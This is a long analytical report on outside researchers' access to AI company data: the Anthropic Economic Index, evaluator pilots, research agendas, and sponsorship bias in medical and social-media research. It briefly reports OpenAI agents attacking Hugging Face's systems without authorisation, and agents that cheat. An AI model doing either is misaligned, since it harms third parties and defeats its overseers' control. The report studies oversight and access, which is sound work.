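|---|---|---|
| Logs of how people use its models | Which tasks people give to AI, and how often they hand over the whole task | Surveys and volunteered conversations |
| Unreleased models | Which effects society should prepare for before a release | The same model, once it is on sale |
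| Records of incidents | How often AI agents do things nobody authorised | Reports from the victims, if they notice |
| Data on its own staff's productivity | How much AI speeds up AI research | Release dates and public test scores |

Researchers can answer many questions without these records, such as whether paralegals' wages have fallen. But they need to see Claude's logs in some form to count how often people hand it a whole task.

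### How private chats become statistics

Anthropic publishes a lot about its logs in the Anthropic Economic Index, but outsiders cannot check the results. For the first edition, in February 2025, Anthropic sampled around a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept only those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). It analysed them with Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights.

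Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the tool works. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions that a researcher has written, such as what task the user is working on. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it converts each of Claude's short answers into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and uses these to sort the answers into groups. Claude then names and describes each group. The software drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which protects people whose requests are unusual. For the Index, Claude also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation.

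Suppose a geography teacher asks Claude for a quiz about rivers. Claude might summarise the request as writing a quiz for schoolchildren, and the conversation would then count towards a task such as preparing teaching materials. The same request from a parent could count towards that task too. The Index therefore measures how often people use Claude for the kinds of tasks teachers do, which may be quite different from how often teachers use it.

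An outsider who downloads the published figures can't check several of the choices behind them. Anthropic picks the week the data comes from, and a week in the school holidays would presumably contain fewer quizzes. Claude classifies each conversation as work-related or not. Because nobody reads the conversations, a badly worded classification question can produce misleading categories without anyone noticing.

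Anthropic is frank about these errors. In its tests, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of the group they were put in, which would be 7,500 in a sample of 250,000. It estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, though the tool puts each conversation in only one group. Running the tool twice on the same data gives different groups. The instructions also encourage Claude to point out harm, so ordinary legal guidance can end up under the label "uncredentialed legal advice".

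The minimum group size makes it harder to detect changes early. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a use that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 would appear 25 times. If the minimum were 50, that use would disappear or merge into a larger group. New uses of AI start small, so they are the most likely to fall below the minimum. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies to protect privacy, which will make this problem worse.

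Since July 2026, anyone has been able to ask Claude questions about the Index (Anthropic, 2026). This makes the data easier to use, but it still comes in categories that Anthropic chose. The ChatGPT figures that OpenAI released for download have the same limitation.

### What three outside teams could do

The pilot in which outside groups studied Claude's users went further, because they chose the questions. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people misuse Claude. The contracts explicitly allow the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. These terms are better than those in OpenAI's request for proposals from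 outside economists, whose papers must also satisfy the company about "appropriate context".

Anthropic removed or redacted less than 5% of the material in each study, mostly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers what it had altered and why, and released the same results to the public. Before the release, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data. They couldn't, but they did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

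The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. The finding about consequential work depends on how Claude distinguishes it from trivial work, and nobody at Stanford could read the conversations to check its judgments.

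Oxford's team studied how people feel when they use Claude and found that users tended to be more positive when Claude's tone was warm. However, Anthropic tested its tool's accuracy on conversation topics, and warns researchers not to cite those figures for judgements about users' emotions.

METR is estimating how much time programmers save with AI. It compares the time each task took with Claude's estimate of how long the task would have taken without AI. Claude's estimates correlated with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, but they could still be consistently too high. If a one-hour task takes 40 minutes with AI, the programmer has saved a third of the time, but if Claude estimates that the task would have taken two hours, the apparent saving is two-thirds. METR's comparison of older and newer models would still be valid as long as Claude exaggerated equally for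 both.

The outsiders still worked under worse conditions than Anthropic's own staff. Employees refine their questions over several weeks by looking at the results, but the outside teams couldn't, because each new batch of data would have needed another privacy review. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that chatbot users had agreed to share. Those conversations are more casual and creative than most use of Claude, so some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this kind of fault.

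The sample also excluded all business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface companies use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's economists do analyse API traffic, and found that nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. The pilot gave outsiders no way to check this finding, which is among the Index's most important for anyone worried about jobs.

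Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and hasn't decided how far to expand it. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted, which is sensible for a trial. If it kept choosing that way, a researcher with no connections at the company would have little chance of getting access.

Researchers don't need a company's permission to study chats that users volunteer. They can read every conversation in WildChat and check their own categories, but people who agree to share their chats probably have less to hide than people who don't. Anthropic may also share interviews with outside researchers if the participants allow it, according to its privacy information. Interviews help researchers learn what people think of AI, but are much less useful for measuring what people do with it.

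### Six days at OpenAI

Incident records are harder to obtain because they can embarrass the company and help attackers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. In findings published on 26 August, they reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

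Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the investigators first had two days on site and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. There was far more material than three people could read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site or more investigators would have helped with this.

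Outsiders had enough access to establish how many agents took part in an incident that OpenAI had good reason to play down. This is strong evidence that people other than employees can study such events. But OpenAI decided whether to give anyone access, and the incident was already public because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. If a lab kept an incident secret, outsiders would be unlikely to know enough to ask for an investigation.

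METR has also tested unreleased models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competing companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### The promise of employee-like access

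GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that testing a model from outside isn't enough because evaluators mostly see how it behaves through the interface customers use, while some risks depend on how the developer uses and governs it internally. GovAI's researchers recommended in September that labs host evaluators continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

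Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed with a list of principles for assessors, one of which was that OpenAI should get time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

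The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then softened its position, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The table compares three of these arrangements, based on the news reports, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

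| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; length not in the announcement | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI chooses which staff they may talk to | OpenAI approves the team and any further requests |
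| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's researchers can't publish something they learn in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what it was. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

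Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called Altman's original pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of the pledge, which seems right.

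Anthropic has kept its promise better, though so far mainly with METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk report, has narrower access and needs approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture is another evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to feel safe.

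METR's study of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows how much these terms matter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which is better than trusting Anthropic's. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

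A larger problem for most deployment research is that embedded evaluators study safety. OpenAI's four assessors will look at whether its models deceive people or evade controls, and whether its staff would notice if they did. None of them will study who loses work when a firm adopts ChatGPT. An economist at a university centre will gain almost nothing from embedded access unless a company creates a similar programme for economics.

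### A legal right to data

In the European Union, researchers who study social media can apply to a national regulator for data instead of relying entirely on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (2022) gives them this right for data held by very large platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves an application, it makes a formal request to the platform. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

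This would solve the problem of companies choosing whom to admit. A critic of Anthropic could apply on the same terms as an economist the company already knew. The objection about trade secrets would remain, but a public official, not the company's lawyers, would judge it.

The law covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. It doesn't apply to AI developers as such, so a chatbot would have to qualify as one of these services. Even then, the research must concern "systemic risks" to society, such as illegal content, threats to elections or harm to children. A study of whether junior analysts lose their jobs to AI might not count.

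The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to help. The Act gives researchers no right to apply for access themselves, so a professor with her own question about Claude's users depends, for now, on an invitation from Anthropic.

### Two teams with the same data

Outsiders have now done some of this work without joining a company, but insiders may still do it better because they can refine their questions and know what the records leave out.

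One test is to give an outside team the same data as an institute and see whether it reaches the same findings. The closest case so far is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report assessed the risks of AI automating research, relying partly on an internal survey about how staff used Anthropic's models. METR read a version that included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic could still have been right about the risk, but a reader who had only Anthropic's account would have thought the evidence stronger than METR did.

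METR's study of programmers could become a second case, because it overlaps with work by Anthropic's economists on the same kind of data. However, METR had its own sample, hadn't finished its analysis by August, and had been in touch with the economists. Anthropic thinks the contact improved both teams' work, which is plausible, but it also makes any agreement between their results less informative.

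A stricter test would give both teams the same sample of conversations and keep the teams apart until they had finished. Because the tool produces different groups each time, Anthropic's economists would first run their own questions twice to measure the ordinary variation. The outside team would then write and run its own questions. If its results differed from Anthropic's by no more than the two in-house runs differed from each other, the institute's other findings would be more credible, and Anthropic would have a weaker case that such research has to happen in-house. If the difference were much larger, someone would have to compare the two sets of questions to find out whether the outsiders had lacked context or the insiders had judged Claude too favourably.

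## Does the founder change which questions are asked?

A lab could influence what the public learns by choosing which questions its staff study, even if outsiders would reach the same answers. This influence is harder to notice than a false finding because every published result may be correct.

### A lopsided picture from accurate studies

Suppose an AI company's institute publishes two studies about paralegals. One finds that AI lets them draft contracts a third faster, and the other finds that a short course helps half of those who lose their jobs to find new ones. Both findings are right, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none. But nobody studies what law firms will pay once they depend on two or three AI suppliers. A minister who reads both studies will probably spend money on courses and none on competition policy.

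Funding can cause this kind of tilt before anyone collects data. In January, Google DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in London to lead work on how economies could function after AGI reshapes the world, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). The company called the economy one of the "most critical and least understood" questions about that world, which is a good reason to hire an economist. But the job description takes the arrival of AGI for granted, so whoever gets the job will mostly study how to live with AGI, leaving others to work out whether a slower arrival would be better.

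Researchers also tend to study what they can count. Anthropic's economists can track what people ask Claude to do from month to month, but they have no similar records of people who refuse to use AI. An economist who already has usage data, and would need a year to collect data on people who refuse, will usually start with usage.

Google DeepMind's work on economic policy shows how a list of options can leave things out. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper on the company's research site, uses a system of several AI agents to rate 24 labour, welfare and tax measures for coping with lost jobs. It recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the state pays people whose income is below a threshold and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. The DeepMind Institute's essay of the same name covers eleven policies. Even if all 24 ratings in the paper are correct, readers can't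 learn from them how the measures compare with breaking up the largest AI companies or limiting how fast those companies release models.

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Basu begins with the same warnings from AI executives that the institutes take seriously, but he wants governments to curb Big Tech's concentrations of wealth. He thinks proposals to pause frontier AI are sensible but may fail, because each company and country has a reason to carry on if the others stop.

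### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this difference by counting papers from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly from the public database OpenAlex, with others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

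The team then used a keyword search and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers about safety and reliability. The model sorted these into eight categories, such as alignment, testing and bias, using only titles and abstracts. The team divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper.

The team also searched for papers containing words that suggest eight high-risk areas, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user). After dividing up joint work, it found 217 from universities (6% of their papers on generative AI) and 67 from companies (4%). Strauss and colleagues concluded that company labs "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use.

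A gap of two percentage points is too small to support such a strong conclusion, and its direction varies by area. We calculated the rates in the table from the paper's counts.

| Area of risk | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 14.8 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 14.8 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 10.1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |
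| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 4.2 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 |

Universities publish far more than companies about medicine, but several of the six universities have medical schools, so commercial motives needn't explain the difference. Without the medical papers, the totals would be about 4.7% for universities and 4.0% for companies. Companies publish twice as much on accuracy, probably because customers complain when a model's output contains fabricated information. Universities and companies publish on persuasion and auditing at nearly equal rates, although a company might have a lot to lose on these subjects. The counts are so small that one more company paper on copyright would raise the companies' rate for that subject by half.

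Misinformation fits the critics' argument better. Universities publish on it at nearly three times the companies' rate, and no medical school explains that.

The keywords are a poor measure of research on deployment. AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), a summary of the same study, claims that only 4% of generative AI papers address AI's impact in real use. But a laboratory test that mentions clinicians would count towards the 4%, while a study of how ChatGPT affects wages might not, since the search terms include "hiring" and "recruiting" but not "wages". The team also had two AI models review the papers on testing. The models classified roughly 15% to 35% of them as dealing substantively with deployed systems, with similar shares for companies and universities.

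The difference is clearer in the kinds of safety research each group did. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%, but their researchers concentrated on alignment and testing. Universities did much more of the influential work on bias, such as whether a model makes more errors about some groups of job applicants or patients than others.

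Companies can also influence what academics study. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of AI research had been growing for years. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Google DeepMind had about 69,000 citations, nearly as many as all six universities combined. A doctoral student who wants to be cited therefore has a reason to choose a subject that the labs have already made popular.

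The journal *IEEE Access* has since published a peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same papers, so it adds no independent evidence. The data end a year before The Anthropic Institute opened and miss nearly all of Anthropic's economic research, including the study of its own workforce. Institutes founded since then may have changed the balance.

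### Three agendas side by side

The agendas allow a more direct comparison. Anthropic's agenda of May 2026 has 35 questions with their own headings. The DeepMind Institute hasn't published an agenda, so the comparison has to rely on its essays, of which there are eight, not counting the launch essay.

The third list comes from a nonprofit. Most of the Strauss team works at the AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council in the United States. Their eight areas of risk are in effect a list of what they want researchers to study more. We sorted and counted the items below ourselves, listing each one once, under the heading closest to its main subject.

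| Heading | The Anthropic Institute | DeepMind Institute | AI Disclosures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and incomes | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Market concentration | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer's own conduct | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Liability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Whether to release a model at all | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowing AI's development or spread | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 16 | 5 | 3 |
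| Total | 35 | 8 | 8 |

Half of the nonprofit's list concerns the developer's conduct or liability, compared with a seventh of Anthropic's questions and an eighth of the DeepMind Institute's essays. We would expect this difference if founders avoid questions about themselves. However, the nonprofit's researchers drew up their list to find out what companies neglect, so it was likely to differ from a company's anyway. The researchers also have interests of their own. For example, the list includes copyright, and one of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded a publishing company.

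The nonprofit's list also has nothing on jobs, market concentration, surveillance or slowing AI down. A subject missing from a company's list therefore doesn't prove that the company is protecting its profits, since people without that motive left out some of the same subjects.

We also can't conclude much from eight essays. Only one of Anthropic's 35 questions is mainly about market concentration. If Google's editors had chosen eight topics at random in the same proportions as Anthropic's, there would still be a 79% chance of no essay on the subject. The three lists also aren't quite the same kind of thing, because an essay may take months to write, far longer than a question.

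Another person would sort some items differently. Anthropic's question about dual-use technology could count as misuse, but it is in the surveillance category because its examples of harm are surveillance and repression. Hassabis's plan for testing models is in the release category because a model could fail the tests, but the plan also allows for a coordinated slowdown. The counts are small, so moving either item would change them a lot.

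### How the founders word their questions

Comparing how questions are worded reveals more than counting them. On market concentration, Anthropic asks how concentrated AI use is across firms, and how this affects their profit margins and workers' share of income. It mentions that only a few companies develop AI, but as background to a question about which countries get access. It also asks how free and open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) affect that access, which is a question about Anthropic's competitors. It doesn't ask whether a few developers, including Anthropic, could charge too much or gain too much political power.

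Anthropic's two questions on liability are how the law could deal with AI agents and whether agents could carry a reliable identity. Both are useful to a court, but a person who lost money because of an agent would also want to know whether the developer has to pay. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract*, a series of essays by economists, policy researchers and political thinkers, covers subjects including AI liability, international taxation and economic rights for AI systems.

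The most revealing difference may be in the questions asked about how AI changes people's behaviour. Anthropic compares this change to the effects of social media and asks what monitoring could help researchers understand it. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies design products to be addictive or flattering because it is profitable. Researchers could answer Anthropic's question thoroughly by observing the change, without asking whether a company chose it or looking at a product manager's sales targets.

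The DeepMind Institute's directors worry mostly about other dangers. In their launch essay they name cybersecurity and biological risks, and a possible loss of control over future self-improving systems, according to Constantin. In each case the harm comes from an attacker or from the AI, not from a company that makes other people worse off by successfully selling a lawful product.

According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein's essay describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: bigger models, new methods, large numbers of cooperating agents, and AI that improves itself. He points out real obstacles, such as the difficulty of coordinating many agents. But as with Cave's essay on utopia, someone who doubts that companies should build such systems would start from a different question.

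Employees may also be reluctant to suggest subjects that embarrass their employer. Google DeepMind staff in London told the Washington Post that a non-disparagement agreement keeps them from raising concerns publicly, according to 24tv.ua's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*.

### Do companies really avoid hard questions?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that its agenda includes questions many companies would avoid, such as who should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. In another question, Anthropic criticises how companies like itself decide what to build, saying that markets steer model improvement towards private returns, so fields such as drug discovery get less investment than they deserve.

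This is a good reply to the claim that the institute only studies comfortable subjects. It is less convincing on slowing down, because Anthropic's question starts from an emergency already under way, and the list doesn't include whether companies should slow down before one. But Dario Amodei publicly called for slower releases four months later, so the company evidently didn't consider the subject forbidden.

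Anthropic also says that the institute's work, such as its analyses of cyber threats, may change how the company releases its technology. The institute's staff may therefore discuss whether to release a particular model, even though none of the 35 questions is about that.

Beliefs may explain some of the pattern better than money does. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger, which they think spread from the labs into university centres. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it studies loss of control rather than wages or market power. If its founders chose that subject because they think it matters most, Anthropic's founders could have chosen theirs for the same reason. In that case, banning company money wouldn't be enough to widen the range of questions. It would also take institutes whose founders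 hold different beliefs.

People also bring their questions with them when they change jobs. Korinek wrote *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* before he joined Anthropic. The first two of its eight challenges, inequality and education, are both in Anthropic's agenda, so his interest in them is unlikely to have come from the company.

University researchers are also constrained in what they study. They need grants and publications, and OpenAI's scheme for outside economists requires them to explain how OpenAI's data would help. Strauss and colleagues' results suggest that independence alone doesn't produce the missing research. None of the 22 papers they found on persuasion and similar behaviour, from either group, dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, though families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over both. University researchers could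 have interviewed teenagers about these problems without a company's permission.

The best argument for company agendas is that a lab may see a question years before anyone else. Anthropic's questions include how to measure the speed of AI research, which outsiders would have had trouble thinking of before labs started using AI for much of that research. Google DeepMind could watch 100 of its agents cheat and report each other, an experiment that few universities would have paid for.

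The publication record only partly supports this argument. Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of AI agents was notably absent from company papers up to March 2025, even though companies were already building agents. About 16 months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The labs may have seen the danger early and kept their work private, or they may not have studied it much. Either way, outsiders relying on the labs' published research would have had little warning.

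### Following agendas over several years

A founder's interests and beliefs usually favour the same questions at any one time, so researchers can't tell from one year of agendas which of the two determines what an institute studies. But a company's commercial interests change, and researchers could check whether its institute's agenda changes with them.

To test whether the founder changes the questions, researchers would first need to save every version of Anthropic's agenda, because Anthropic plans to revise it and a question could disappear unnoticed. Each year, two people who didn't know which organisation had written a question would judge whether an honest answer could cost an AI developer money. The researchers would repeat this process for several university centres and nonprofits, because a subject can also go out of fashion everywhere at once.

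The researchers would also have to count finished studies, because Anthropic could keep a question about market concentration on its list for five years without publishing anything on it. Its best-known economic studies of 2026, on growth scenarios, retraining and its own workforce, are largely about jobs and incomes. That may be because Anthropic started with the subjects its economists knew best.

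Changes in how a company makes money would provide the strongest evidence. OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which gave it a new reason to want people to spend longer using it. Researchers could count OpenAI's studies of persuasion and dependence in the three years before and after that decision, and compare them with studies from universities and from a lab that sells no advertising. If only OpenAI's count fell, its commercial interests would be the likely cause. If all three fell, or none did, the comparison would not support that explanation. Anthropic's planned share sale offers a similar test, because its managers will then also have to consider outside shareholders when they decide which of the 35 questions to fund.

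## Does company money or employment change what is found and published?

Even after a lab has decided which questions to study, its money can affect the answers. Suppose OpenAI's economists want to know whether ChatGPT saves accountants time. They could compare accountants who use ChatGPT with colleagues who use no AI, though comparing them with colleagues who use a rival product would be fairer. They could run five studies and publish only the two that show the largest savings. Or an economist could decide not to propose a study of accountants who lost their jobs because she thinks it would hurt her career.

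These are examples of biased design, selective publication and self-censorship. Each can produce sponsorship bias, a systematic tendency of sponsored research to favour the sponsor, even when nobody falsifies data. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, because a study that nobody dared to propose usually leaves no trace. A careful reader can spot a poor comparison in a published paper, and an unpublished study at least leaves a draft.

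### Company-sponsored medical research

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias. Most clinical trial reports disclose who paid for the trial, and trials within a field are often similar enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The review includes 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The table gives the main results. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

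| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independently sponsored studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence for this as moderate, for conclusions as low, and for harms as very low. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be either more or less likely to make a product look safe.

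The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment, and about as well on random assignment, follow-up and reporting all the planned outcomes. Cochrane's reviewers therefore concluded that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks don't measure. For example, a company could run an otherwise flawless trial that tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival drug. It could also leave failed trials unpublished, so that reviewers mostly see the successes. A more innocent explanation is that companies pay for large trials only when they already have good reason to expect a drug to work.

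More recent evidence suggests that employment may matter as well as money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials with a company employee among the authors and in 79% of the others. Dividing the trials by funding gave almost the same figures, 92% for those with only company funding and 80% for those with mixed funding. Many trials probably had both a company author and only company funding, so these figures can't separate the two influences. Successful trials also tend to attract more citations, which may explain why all the percentages are high.

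Such a comparison is harder in AI research than in medicine because it is less clear which findings count as favourable to the sponsor. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an Anthropic study that forecast mass unemployment might frighten customers, or it might persuade investors that Claude is extremely powerful. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to shape regulation in its favour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). If he is right, an alarming result can serve the sponsor.

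There is also less independent AI research to compare with, because universities can't collect their own samples of Claude's business traffic the way they can run their own drug trials. So the figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to AI. But medical research does show that technically careful studies can still favour their sponsors, and that the usual checks can miss this bias.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

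Research on social media is closer to research on AI, because the companies hold the data and can run experiments that nobody else can. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They checked whether any author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or collaborated with their employees during the three to five years covered by the journal's disclosure rules.

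The team found such ties in 49% of the papers. Only 20% revealed a tie anywhere in the text, including in the authors' listed employers, and in 13% the authors declared a competing interest. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the team could find in public records.

Editors and reviewers also had company ties. About a third of the papers with an academic editor were handled by one with recent ties, and none of these ties were disclosed in the published papers. After adding an estimate for anonymous reviewers, the team concluded that only about one paper in five had no author, editor or reviewer with ties. This figure is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who let journals publish their names.

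A tie to a company doesn't necessarily bias a researcher's work. Under the study's definition, a professor who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher has a tie when she publishes research about Twitter, though few readers would suspect her of favouring Twitter for that reason. The team didn't test whether tied authors reported more flattering results, so they have no equivalent of the risk ratio from medicine.

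Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with company ties were more common than expected in research on how users share misinformation, and less common in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. They suspect that company support directs attention towards users' choices and away from product design. But they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people whose interests already suited them.

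The ties were concentrated among a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had ties. The economics of AI could develop similarly if the same few economists keep winning access to labs' data, since they would also be the obvious reviewers of each other's papers.

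The true numbers may be higher, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding that the team found on editors' CVs. It is also hard to avoid the industry altogether. Two of the team's four members disclosed that they belong to a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

### Meta's election studies

Meta tried to address such suspicions when it studied its own effect on the 2020 US election. Its terms were stronger than those OpenAI offered outside economists six years later. Facebook (2020) announced that two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, had picked 15 other academics to work with the company's researchers on how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. The company wouldn't pay the academics or veto their findings. It could review papers before publication, but only to remove confidential or personal information.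 Both sides would also register their hypotheses in advance, so that nobody could drop an unwelcome result unnoticed.

The company also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said he considered the work rigorous and trustworthy but didn't recommend it as a model, calling it "independence by permission".

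Meta paid for the studies and kept the raw data. The academics had the final word on study design and interpretation, and could check the code, but they couldn't analyse individual users' data on their own computers. They could ask volunteers to leave Facebook for a while, or show them posts in chronological order, but Meta refused to let the academics invent and test new features that might have reduced polarisation.

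One team asked for data on who follows whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

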